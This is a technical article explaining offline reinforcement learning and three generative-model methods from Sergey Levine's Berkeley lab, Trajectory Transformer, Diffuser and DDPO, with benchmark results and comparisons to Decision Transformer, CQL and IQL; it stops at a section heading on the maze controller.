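# Trajectory Transformer, Diffuser and DDPO: generative models for decision-making from Sergey Levine's lab at Berkeley

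## Reinforcement learning from recorded data, and the lab behind the three methods

Trajectory Transformer, Diffuser and DDPO are three machine-learning methods that Sergey Levine's Robotic AI and Learning Lab (RAIL) at the University of California, Berkeley published between 2021 and 2023. All three combine reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act, with generative models, the kind of network that writes text and draws pictures. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced Trajectory Transformer, a small language-model architecture trained on records of simulated robots' movements, which plans by continuing the record. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, which starts with random noise and gradually cleans it up into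 a complete plan. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, short for denoising diffusion policy optimization. While the first two methods use generative models to plan, DDPO uses reinforcement learning to retrain an image generator so that its pictures earn more of a chosen reward.

Michael Janner, then a doctoral student of Levine's, is first author of the Trajectory Transformer paper and joint first author of the other two, with Yilun Du of MIT on Diffuser and Kevin Black of Berkeley on DDPO. Du also worked on DDPO. The first two papers are control research, about getting simulated robots to move well. The DDPO paper uses different vocabulary and tests whether training can make image models "align with a variety of user-specified objectives", meaning score well on a chosen reward. Janner held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy,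 a grant-making organisation, during all three projects. In *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, the thesis that ties the first two papers together, Janner (2023) credits two managers of that fellowship for the push to think about the larger impacts of the work. The National Science Foundation and, for DDPO, the US Office of Naval Research also provided support, and Microsoft and Google donated computing.

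### A robot in a maze

A small wheeled robot has to reach the exit of a maze. Its *state* is everything that matters about its current situation, here its position and speed. An *action* is a push from its motors. After each action the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is 1 if it has just reached the exit and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, that picks an action for each state. One run through the maze produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards $(s_0, a_0, r_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots)$, where the subscript is the environment step $t$, which counts time in the task.

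The *return* is the total reward of a trajectory. Researchers usually discount it, multiplying each reward by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 for every step of delay:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that gets out on its third action gets a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and one that needs ten actions gets about 0.39. A higher return therefore means a shorter route, although the robot gets no instructions about routes. *Reward-to-go* is the discounted sum of rewards from a given step onward, with the discounting restarted at that step. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest possible average return.

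A *Q-function* is a learned estimate of the return that follows from taking a given action in a given state. In the last stretch of corridor, the action that reaches the exit has a Q-value of 1, the correct action one step earlier has 0.9, and the one before that has 0.81. A robot with an accurate Q-function can reach the exit without a map by taking the action with the highest Q-value at every junction.

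### Learning from a fixed recording

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions in the maze, improves its policy a little, and goes back to collect more experience. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm gets a fixed log of transitions (state, action, reward, next state) that some other policy collected, and must produce the best policy it can from that log alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as a case where this may be the only option, because hospitals have treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

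Suppose a robot turned left at a certain junction in all thousand of its recorded runs, so the log has no record of what a right turn leads to. A policy that copies the log is safe here, but it will never do better than the log. The goal is to do better, which means departing from the recorded behaviour, and every departure raises a "what if" question that cannot be answered directly from the data. Levine and his co-authors put these counterfactual questions at the core of the problem. The technical term for the difficulty is *distributional shift*, meaning that a network trained on one distribution of states and actions has to perform on another.

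Levine and colleagues illustrate the size of this problem with a result that assumes favorable conditions, in which the algorithm is given the correct action for every recorded state. If the policy it learns errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes over a run of $H$ steps is $H^2\epsilon$, ignoring a constant. If the learner can also visit new states with its own policy and get the correct actions for them, the guarantee improves to $H\epsilon$. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the first guarantee is 100 mistakes and the second is one. The extra factor of $H$ arises because one wrong turn can put the robot in a corridor that no recorded run ever entered, and every later action may then be wrong as well.

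A good algorithm can still learn to do better than the best run in the log. If some recorded runs go from A to B and others from B to C, it can work out how to get from A to C. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this *stitching* in *D4RL*. But no algorithm can reliably find a reward in a part of the maze that the log doesn't cover.

### Learning values, or learning a model

One standard approach learns the Q-function by the Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

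$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

(If chance affects the next state, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states.) Training adjusts a network until the two sides agree on the recorded transitions, which spreads the reward at the exit backwards through the maze one step at a time. It also stitches recorded paths together, because the value at B does not depend on how the robot reached B.

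The $\max$ is the weak point in offline learning. It ranges over all actions, including the right turn that nobody took, for which the network's output is a guess. If the guess is too high, the maximum selects it and the recursion copies the error into the values of earlier states. An online learner would try the turn and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't. Most remedies add pessimism, either by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour or, as in conservative Q-learning (CQL), by lowering the values of actions that the data do not support.

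The other approach learns how the world works and uses search to choose actions. A network called a one-step *dynamics model* learns to predict the next state from the present state and action. A planner then uses the model to predict where many possible action sequences would lead, and picks the one with the highest predicted return. Usually the robot carries out only the first action before planning again. Janner lists several advantages. Fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning, which works reliably given enough data, and engineers have long had good trajectory optimisers for systems whose dynamics they know. The same model can also be used for a new goal in the same maze, and a person can inspect the predicted outcome behind any decision. Yet the Diffuser paper says this approach "rarely works as described".

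### Why long plans go wrong

Part of the reason is *compounding error*. To look fifty steps ahead, a one-step model has to take its own output as input forty-nine times. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) separates the error that comes from the model being imperfect from the error that comes from its input being wrong after the first step. How fast the error grows depends on whether the system magnifies small differences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rough bound of $\epsilon L^H/(L-1)$ for a one-step error of at most $\epsilon$, a horizon of $H$ steps, and dynamics that stretch a difference between two states by at most a factor $L > 1$ per step. With a one-step error of one millimetre and a stretch of 10% per step, the bound after fifty steps is about 1.2 metres, enough to put a robot's predicted position in the wrong corridor.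 This is a worst case, and the errors stay small in a system that damps out differences.

Legged robots are not such a system. For a comparison in Trajectory Transformer, Janner and colleagues tuned a well-regarded ensemble of one-step networks on a simulated humanoid but could not get accurate predictions for more than a few dozen steps. They also note that standard models tend to predict single steps very well and long sequences poorly, so a model can pass the usual test while the plans built on it fail. One common precaution is to keep imagined runs short and start them from recorded states. Another, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, is to train the model on whole stretches of trajectory instead of single steps.

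A second problem, *model exploitation*, occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because its learned model of the world is wrong about them. Better search makes this worse. Suppose the planner compares ten thousand routes. Nearly all of the predictions are accurate, and the best route the robot can actually follow reaches the exit in ten steps, for a return of 0.39. But no recorded run hit one thin wall, so the network wrongly predicts that the robot can pass through it. A route through the wall appears to take three steps and earn 0.81, so the planner picks it and the real robot hits the wall. Good average accuracy offers little protection, because searching for the highest predicted return favors the rare cases where the model overestimates it.

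Both planning papers compare the result to *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Both procedures search for inputs that make a network produce the desired output, and both tend to find inputs that the network's training did not cover. Janner and colleagues say in the Diffuser paper that this is why methods that plan with learned models tend to use crude search, such as trying random action sequences and keeping the best. Learning offline makes the problem harder because the model cannot correct its mistakes by interacting with the environment, as Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023) point out in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

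The first two RAIL papers address these problems by changing the model to generate actions together with states, so that a candidate plan resembles something in the recordings. The two papers use different kinds of generative model.

### Two kinds of generative model

An *autoregressive* model produces a sequence one *token* at a time, where each token is an item from a fixed list, such as a fragment of a word. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate a sequence, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Trajectory Transformer works the same way as a language model, but its tokens stand for small ranges of values of position, speed, motor force and reward. It plans with *beam search*, which extends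 several promising partial sequences in parallel. Errors can still compound because the model bases each prediction on its own earlier outputs, and it takes experiments to determine whether it drifts less than a one-step model.

A *diffusion model* works on the entire object at once. During training, a program takes a real example, adds a known amount of random noise, and has the network estimate the noise from the corrupted version. To generate, it starts from pure noise $x^K$ and removes noise in $K$ small steps, with the denoising step $k$ counting down from $K$ to 0. At each step it draws the next, slightly cleaner version from a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution:

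$$p_\theta(x^{k-1} \mid x^k) = \mathcal{N}\big(x^{k-1};\ \mu_\theta(x^k, k),\ \Sigma_k\big)$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the mean, which comes from the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\Sigma_k$ is the spread, which the designer fixes in advance for each $k$. The object $x$ can be a picture, in which case the network usually sees a text prompt as well, or it can be a whole trajectory. With trajectories there are two clocks to keep apart. The symbol $s_t^k$ means the state at environment step $t$ of the plan, as the plan stands at denoising step $k$. (The original papers use other letters, and the DDPO paper writes $t$ for the denoising step.)

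Diffuser and DDPO both rely on this formula. Diffuser's *guidance* shifts the mean towards plans with a higher predicted return. DDPO requires the probability of each of the generator's choices, which is easy to compute for a single Gaussian draw but intractable for a finished picture.

### How to read a D4RL score

Trajectory Transformer and Diffuser both report results on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets with simulators for testing the policies that come out. Levine is one of its authors too. Raw returns differ wildly from task to task, so Fu and colleagues rescale them:

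$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches a reference expert. The meaning of 100 depends on the task. For HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body has to run, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. A policy with an average return of 5,000 therefore scores 42.5, and one point equals about 124 units of return.

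| Tasks | What the agent does | What a score of 100 means |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | Moves a simulated body forward | The return of an agent trained online with a standard algorithm |
| Maze2D | Steers a ball to a fixed goal | The return of the hand-designed controller that collected the data |
| AntMaze | Walks a four-legged robot to a goal | An estimate of the highest possible score |

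A Maze2D score can exceed 100. This means the policy beat a hand-written controller, but the policy's route may still be imperfect. AntMaze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing, so its score is the percentage of successful runs.

The locomotion tasks come with datasets of differing quality. "Medium" is a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" is everything recorded while that policy was learning, including its poor early attempts, and "medium-expert" mixes expert runs with weaker ones in equal parts. A score of 45 can be a good result on medium data and a poor one on medium-expert, where half of the data shows expert behaviour. Fu and colleagues warn that when researchers tune an algorithm's settings by testing it in the simulator, someone with only recorded data cannot do the same and should expect lower scores than the published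 ones.

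## Trajectory Transformer: planning by predicting tokens

A robot's log consists of continuous measurements, so Janner and colleagues turn each one into a token before training. Take Hopper, the one-legged body in D4RL. Its state is 11 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and its action is 3 numbers, one per motor. The method divides the recorded range of each number into 100 bins and replaces the number with the label of its bin. It treats the reward and the reward-to-go the same way. One environment step then becomes

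$$s_t^1, \dots, s_t^{11},\ a_t^1, a_t^2, a_t^3,\ r_t,\ R_t$$

where the superscripts here number the dimensions and $R_t$ is the reward-to-go. That makes 11 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 16 tokens, so a run of 1,000 steps is a text of 16,000 tokens.

The bins can be uniform or quantile-based. Uniform bins all have the same width, which preserves distances, but a few extreme values can widen every bin and leave many empty. Quantile bins each hold an equal share of the recorded values, so they are narrower where the data are dense. With either kind, rounding limits how precise a prediction can be.

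The network is a four-layer version of GPT, the architecture behind OpenAI's language models, and trains in 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. Training maximises the log-probability of every recorded token given the tokens before it:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(s_t^i \mid s_t^{<i}, \tau_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P_\theta(a_t^j \mid a_t^{<j}, s_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log P_\theta(r_t \mid s_t, a_t, \tau_{<t}) + \log P_\theta(R_t \mid r_t, s_t, a_t, \tau_{<t})\Big)$$

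$N$ and $M$ are the numbers of state and action dimensions, and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. The first term trains a dynamics model, the second trains a copy of the policy that collected the data, and the last two train a reward predictor. Other methods often use a separate network for each.

Predicting a state one dimension at a time takes many tokens, but it lets the model represent several distinct outcomes, which a single Gaussian cannot. If a foot might either slip or grip, the first few tokens can determine which happens, and the rest can be consistent with it. A Gaussian prediction would peak somewhere between the two.

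### Beam search as a planner

Ordinary beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each by every possible token, and retains the most probable results. On its own this reproduces typical behaviour from the log. To get better behaviour, Janner and colleagues use probability to propose transitions and reward to choose among sequences of them:

1. Start from the last few recorded steps and the current state.
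2. Extend each candidate by a whole transition: an action, its reward and reward-to-go, and the next state. With the default settings, the planner draws each action token from the 20 most probable bins and takes the single most probable bin for each number in the next state.
3. Score each candidate by the rewards predicted so far plus the predicted reward-to-go, and keep the best 256.
4. Repeat until the candidates are 15 steps long. Carry out the first action of the best one, observe the real next state, and plan again.

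The planner uses reward-to-go because a 15-step search would otherwise ignore everything that happens later. The estimate is rough, since it predicts the future rewards of the policy that collected the data, and the planner should do better than that policy. But it is easy to learn because the targets are sums of recorded rewards, so training needs no Bellman recursion.

Drawing actions from the same model as states also limits model exploitation, because an action that nobody took in a similar state has low probability and rarely enters the search. The protection is partial, because the ranking still favours plausible sequences that the model overrates.

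Two variants need no rewards. The imitation variant uses plain beam search to look for the most probable continuation. After training on expert data, it scored 104 in Hopper and 109 in Walker2d. The goal-reaching variant puts the desired final state at the front of the sequence, so every later prediction can depend on it. In a grid world of rooms and doors, it reached 94% of the goals on maps not used in training.

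This search is slow. Choosing one action in Hopper requires predicting about 61,000 tokens (256 candidates of 15 steps, with 16 tokens per step). Janner and colleagues report that choosing an action could take several seconds with a long context, which is too slow to control most robots in real time. They add that a smaller search often worked just as well.

### Accuracy, scores and a borrowed Q-function

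After training on runs of a single policy controlling a simulated humanoid, Trajectory Transformer produced 100-step continuations that looked the same as real ones, whereas the ensemble of one-step networks failed after a few dozen steps. Janner and colleagues also sampled 1,000 continuations from one starting point and measured how likely the states in real runs were under the distribution of those samples. By this measure, Trajectory Transformer's error grew far more slowly than the ensemble's.

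In a further test, Janner and colleagues cut the context to a single previous step. Accuracy stayed about the same as long as the state was fully visible, but the longer context mattered more when they hid each state dimension with 50% probability. So most of the gain came from the architecture and the token-by-token prediction of states, and long memory contributed little in the standard task.

The table gives average D4RL scores. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning that copies the recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values offline. Decision Transformer is a sequence model that takes a desired return as input.

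| Method | Locomotion, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer, quantile bins | 78.9 | – |
| Trajectory Transformer, uniform bins | 72.6 | – |
| Trajectory Transformer with IQL's Q-function | – | 84.0 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 44.9 |
| IQL | – | 63.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 11.8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 47.7 | 10.9 |

Trajectory Transformer performs about as well as CQL on locomotion. Its 1.3-point lead is small compared with the standard errors, which reach 7 points on single datasets. The difference between uniform and quantile bins comes almost entirely from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where uniform bins scored 40.8 and quantile bins 95.0 because uniform bins were too coarse for the expert's fast, precise movements. Without that dataset, uniform bins average 76.6 and quantile bins 76.9.

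AntMaze is a harder test of the idea because the only reward is at the goal, and few recorded runs go all the way there from the start. Predicted reward-to-go is therefore almost no help in choosing which way to turn. Janner and colleagues replaced it with the Q-function from IQL, which was learned by dynamic programming, the family of methods built on the Bellman recursion. The combination beat IQL by 21 points on average. The results for individual mazes are less certain, since each score is based on 15 runs. On one of the two large-maze datasets, the combination scored 60.0 with a standard error of 12.7, against 47.5 for IQL.

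Planning with the Q-function thus outperformed IQL's own policy, but the Q-function had to be learned first. This weakens the paper's more ambitious suggestion that sequence modelling could replace most of the components of reinforcement learning. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the idea may be most practical when combined with dynamic programming.

### When a good outcome is only luck

The D4RL tasks are nearly deterministic, so the same action in the same state almost always leads to the same result. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) shows what can go wrong when results are random. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal chance, an average of 0. Action 2 gives 6 or 4, an average of 5. The training data contains many examples of all four outcomes,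 and the model has learned their probabilities perfectly.

Beam search generates candidates that contain both an action and its outcome: action 1 with +10, action 1 with −10, action 2 with +6, and action 2 with +4. It ranks them by return and carries out action 1 because the candidate with +10 comes first. This ranking is wrong because the agent can choose its action but not the outcome. More data would not help, and a wider search makes it more likely that some candidate includes a lucky outcome.

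By default, the planner keeps only the most probable next state, but this does not fix the problem. If +10 had a 51% chance, the planner would keep only that outcome and still choose action 1.

Villaflor and colleagues address this by training two models, one for the agent's behaviour and one for the world's response. Each takes a short discrete code as input, which might stand for something like "follow closely" in the first model and "the car ahead brakes" in the second. Each model has at most 16 codes, so there are at most 256 combinations. The planner predicts the return of every combination, finds the worst response to each behaviour, and picks the behaviour whose worst case is best. In the example, it compares −10 with 4 and picks action 2. This rule is cautious and does not maximise the average return, so the planner would also choose action 2 over an action that returned either 3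 or 100.

The SPLT method was tested in simulated driving. In a toy task, the car ahead brakes hard half the time, without warning. The other tests were NoCrash and Leaderboard, two benchmarks in the CARLA driving simulator.

| Method | Toy task: return | Toy task: runs without a crash | NoCrash: success | Leaderboard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT | 78.5 | 100% | 96.3% | 68.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 58.8 | 100% | 89.0% | 55.7 |
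| Trajectory Transformer, wider search | 67.3 | 91.7% | – | – |
| Decision Transformer, highest recorded return as target | 28.5 | 50% | 92.0% | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 | 100% | 96.0% | 70.4 |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 | 100% | 95.3% | 51.7 |
| IQL | – | – | 99.0% | 66.5 |

The toy task results support the argument. With its default search, Trajectory Transformer drove much like behaviour cloning, and with a wider search it sometimes hit the car in front because it had picked a future in which that car never braked. The CARLA results are less clear. SPLT beat Trajectory Transformer on both benchmarks, but a hand-tuned Decision Transformer did about as well as SPLT, and IQL did better than either on NoCrash. Villaflor and colleagues only suspect that optimism explains Trajectory Transformer's failures in CARLA.

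### Decision Transformer: conditioning on a return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) appeared at the same time as Trajectory Transformer and also trains a GPT-style network on recorded trajectories. It produces each action in one pass through the network, without a search. Each step has three tokens: the reward-to-go (the undiscounted sum of the remaining rewards), the whole state and the whole action. The network learns to predict only the action. The user sets the first reward-to-go to a target return, say 3,600 in Hopper. If the first action earns a reward of 3, the next reward-to-go is 3,597.

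Chen and colleagues asked whether the method was simply imitating the best part of the dataset. They compared it with behaviour cloning on only the top 10%, 25% or 40% of the data and found that, where data were plentiful, cloning the right share could match or beat other offline methods.

In *RvS* (2021), which Levine co-wrote, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues went further and removed the Transformer. A plain two-layer network that received the state and a target performed about as well on most tasks. They also varied the target on a Walker2d dataset that mixes data from a medium policy and an expert one. A target of 100 produced a score of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network could reproduce either policy but nothing in between. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target up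 to roughly the best recorded return, then drops sharply at higher targets.

On AntMaze, Emmons and colleagues' network averaged 53.5 when given the goal's location and 25.6 when given a target return, compared with 50.6 for the published CQL results. This qualifies the lesson about dynamic programming, because it shows that supervised learning can cope with some tasks that seem to require stitching. However, the better result requires knowing where the goal is, which methods that learn only from rewards don't need, and it is still below IQL's 63.2.

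Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out the theory. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on a return $g$ becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the policy that collected the data. In other words, it takes the recorded behaviour and gives more weight to actions that were often followed by $g$. In the example from Villaflor and colleagues, with a log of random choices and a target of 10, action 1 gets probability $0.5 \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 1$. So Decision Transformer makes the same mistake as beam search.

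A lower target would fix that case, but not all cases. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, and the good action makes up only 10% of the logged actions. Both actions then account for equally many successes, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A policy conditioned on success picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, whereas always picking the good action would succeed 90% of the time.

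Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

for a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Here $\epsilon$ is the chance that a step departs from its usual result, and $\alpha$ is the least probability, from any starting state, that the recorded policy achieves the target. The guarantee also requires lowering the target by each reward received, as Decision Transformer does. In a deterministic task the gap vanishes, provided the log contains the target return at all. But $\alpha$ can shrink exponentially as tasks get longer, and then no realistic log is large enough.

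Return conditioning also cannot, in general, stitch together parts of different runs, as the Bellman recursion can. Suppose the runs that start at A pass through B and then fail, while other runs start at B and succeed. No run from A is labeled a success, so the model has no example to follow when conditioned on success at A. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude Trajectory Transformer from their analysis because it plans, but its result on AntMaze suggests that it still needed learned values.

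### Sequence models against value learning since 2023

For a while, return conditioning seemed to have an advantage when rewards were sparse. In *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) compared Decision Transformer with CQL on the nine locomotion datasets. With the usual rewards, CQL scored 83.6 and Decision Transformer scored 77.5. When they moved each run's whole reward to its last step, CQL fell to 40.8, while Decision Transformer barely changed, at 76.6. This is probably because CQL must pass the reward back through hundreds of steps, whereas Decision Transformer's return labels include it at every step.

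Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, reran the sparse version with a simpler competitor, which keeps only the top 10% of trajectories and trains a small network to imitate them. It averaged 78.2 against 75.4 for Decision Transformer and won on seven of the nine datasets, with half the parameters and a third of the training time. The difference in averages is smaller than the spread between runs, so the result is best read as a tie. Even a tie counts against the more elaborate method, and it fits the earlier signs that return conditioning mostly selects good trajectories to copy.

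Value learning can also fail on long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), with Levine as senior author, tested standard offline methods on four long robotics tasks with up to a billion transitions of training data, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the methods solved all four tasks. Park and colleagues attribute this to the Bellman recursion, whose errors add up over the length of the task. Next-token prediction doesn't accumulate errors this way during training.

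The study's main fix for value learning was to sum many real rewards before relying on the network's estimate, which is closer to the plain reward-to-go that Trajectory Transformer uses. It helped considerably, though no method mastered all the tasks. The study doesn't show that sequence models do better, since it tested neither Transformer method and pure imitation also fell short. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

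Much of the later work combines the two approaches. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a line of successors to Decision Transformer that replace the recorded return with a value from dynamic programming, and Omori and colleagues cite one hybrid that consistently beat both of the methods it combined on D4RL. Trajectory Transformer had already used such a value on AntMaze in 2021. Janner then worked on the other weak part, the search. He argues in his thesis that accurate sequence models were still limited by the search algorithms around them, and that generating a plan and optimising it should become nearly the same operation.

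## Diffuser: planning by denoising a whole trajectory

Diffuser merges the two operations by making a plan the way an image model makes a picture. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes noise until the array holds a complete trajectory, with the first step and the last taking shape together. Janner and colleagues gave up the left-to-right order of Trajectory Transformer because a plan depends on where it is going. Physics runs forwards, so the present state and action are enough to predict the next state. But for a robot that has to reach a particular exit, a good next state depends on the exit as well. The planner needs $p(s_1 \mid s_0, s_T)$, which a model that generates states in time order does not naturally supply. (Trajectory Transformer's goal-reaching variant got round this by putting the goal at the front of the sequence.)

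### The array and the network

The array has one column per environment step, with the state above the action:

$$\tau = \big[\,x_0,\ x_1,\ \dots,\ x_T\,\big], \qquad x_t = \begin{pmatrix} s_t \\ a_t \end{pmatrix}$$

For Hopper, each column holds 14 numbers, 11 for the state and 3 for the action. Locomotion plans are 32 steps long, so a whole plan has 448 numbers. The values are not discretized into bins, and the plan does not include rewards.

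The denoising network is a U-Net, a design used in many image generators, which compresses its input in stages and then expands it again. Image U-Nets slide small filters across the height and width of a picture. Diffuser's filters slide only along time, because the physics is the same at every time step, while the array's other dimension holds different kinds of quantities, such as joint angles and motor forces. The same filters work on an array of any length, so the user can get a longer plan by supplying a longer array of noise.

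Each filter covers only a few neighbouring timesteps, so a single denoising step can make a state consistent with those just before and after it, but not with the whole route. Repeated denoising steps spread that consistency along the trajectory. If one denoising step can reconcile states up to ten timesteps apart, twenty can carry a correction across two hundred.

Local checking also lets Diffuser join pieces of different recordings. Janner and colleagues trained a model only on straight-line paths and found that it could produce V-shaped ones, which follow one recorded line to a crossing point and leave along another. Nearly every short stretch of such a path resembles the training data. A model that fitted the recordings perfectly would give V-shaped paths no probability, so this stitching depends on the network learning the distribution of whole trajectories only approximately.

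### Guidance: pushing a plan towards reward

Left alone, the model generates behaviour like that in the log. To get better behaviour, Janner and colleagues sample from a reweighted distribution:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p_\theta(\tau)\, h(\tau)$$

The first factor is high for plausible trajectories and the second for desirable ones. The form of $h$ comes from a view called *control as inference*, which treats the choice of good actions as a problem of conditional probability. Imagine that every step carries a label $O_t$, equal to 1 if the step was optimal, with $p(O_t = 1) = \exp(r_t)$. (Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. With plans of fixed length, subtracting a constant from every reward arranges that without changing the ranking.) The probability that every step is optimal is then

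$$h(\tau) = \prod_t \exp(r_t) = \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big) = \exp(J(\tau))$$

where $J$ is the return of the plan. One extra unit of return multiplies a plan's weight by about 2.7.

Sampling from this distribution exactly is intractable, but a small change to each denoising step approximates it. Near the mean $\mu$ of the step, $J$ is roughly a straight line with slope $g = \nabla J(\mu)$. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line gives another Gaussian with the same spread and a shifted mean:

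$$\mathcal{N}(\tau;\ \mu, \Sigma)\, e^{g^\top \tau} \propto \mathcal{N}(\tau;\ \mu + \Sigma g,\ \Sigma)$$

With an adjustable strength $\alpha$, the guided step becomes

$$\tau^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \alpha\, \Sigma_k \nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma_k\big)$$

Suppose one number in the plan has a mean of 0.50, $\alpha$ is 1 and the gradient is 5. At an early denoising step with variance 0.04, guidance moves the mean to 0.50 + 0.04 × 5 = 0.70. At a late step with variance 0.0004, the same gradient moves it only to 0.502. Guidance therefore affects the broad shape of the plan while the plan is still mostly noise, and barely changes the final details.

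The gradient comes from a second network, built like the first half of the U-Net, which learns to predict return from noisy trajectories. Its predictions can be wrong, so guidance can still lead to model exploitation. The trajectory model counteracts this by pulling every step back towards recorded behaviour, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two models. Janner and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ on every task except Hopper medium-expert, which needed 0.0001.

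Because the reward is separate from the trajectory model, a user can plan for a new reward without retraining the model, or combine several rewards by adding their gradients.

### Goals as missing pixels

Some tasks are easier to state as a constraint than as a reward. A plan for reaching an exit must begin at the robot's current state and end at the exit, with anything plausible in between. Image models solve the same problem when they fill in a missing part of a photograph, a task called *inpainting*. Diffuser writes the known states into the first and last columns after every denoising step, and the network adjusts the other columns until they fit.

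Guided planning uses inpainting too, since every plan has to start from the current state. The control loop works as follows:

1. Observe the current state and fill an array with random noise.
2. Apply the guided denoising steps one after another, restoring the current state in the first column after each.
3. Carry out the first action of the finished plan, observe the result and start again.

This takes a lot of computation, because each action requires a full run of the diffusion model, which takes 20 denoising steps in locomotion and 100 in block stacking. A *warm start* reduces the computation by adding a little noise to the previous plan and then removing it. On Walker2d medium-expert, warm starts let Diffuser use a tenth of the denoising steps with minimal loss in score.

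### What Diffuser achieved

| Tasks | Diffuser | IQL | CQL | Conventional planner with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, fixed goal | 119.5 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| Maze2D, new goal each run | 129.4 | 16.9 | – | 21.5 |
| Block stacking, 3 tasks | 54.4 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Locomotion, 9 datasets | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.6 | – |

Diffuser's most striking results are in mazes, where the reward arrives only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away. Value learning has to propagate that reward back through all those steps, whereas Diffuser takes the goal as a constraint and generates a route to it. Changing the goal requires changing only one column of the array. When the goal changed in every run, Diffuser's score stayed high, while a version of IQL that was also given the goal fell to 16.9. MPPI, a conventional planner that improves action sequences by randomly perturbing them,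 did badly even with the maze's true dynamics, so the difficulty here is in the search, and better prediction would not remove it.

A single Diffuser model was trained on 10,000 demonstrations of block stacking with a simulated robot arm, then tested on three tasks: building a tall tower, building one in a given order, and rearranging blocks to match a reference. In the second and third tasks, one guide steered plans toward the desired final arrangement and another toward contact between the arm and the right block. On a scale where 100 is a perfect stack, CQL scored 24.4 on the first task and 0 on the other two, while Diffuser scored between 45.6 and 58.9 on all three.

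On locomotion tasks, Diffuser scores about the same as CQL and IQL, and slightly below Trajectory Transformer's 78.9. These tasks reward running forward at every step, so planning far ahead helps less.

Janner and colleagues also put the trained model inside MPPI, using it only as a simulator to predict the results of candidate actions. The combination performed no better than random, even though the model can generate good plans. They conclude that Diffuser's strength comes from combining modelling and planning rather than from more accurate prediction. The model may also have failed because MPPI tries random action sequences, which look nothing like the logged data it was trained on.

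### The controller in the maze

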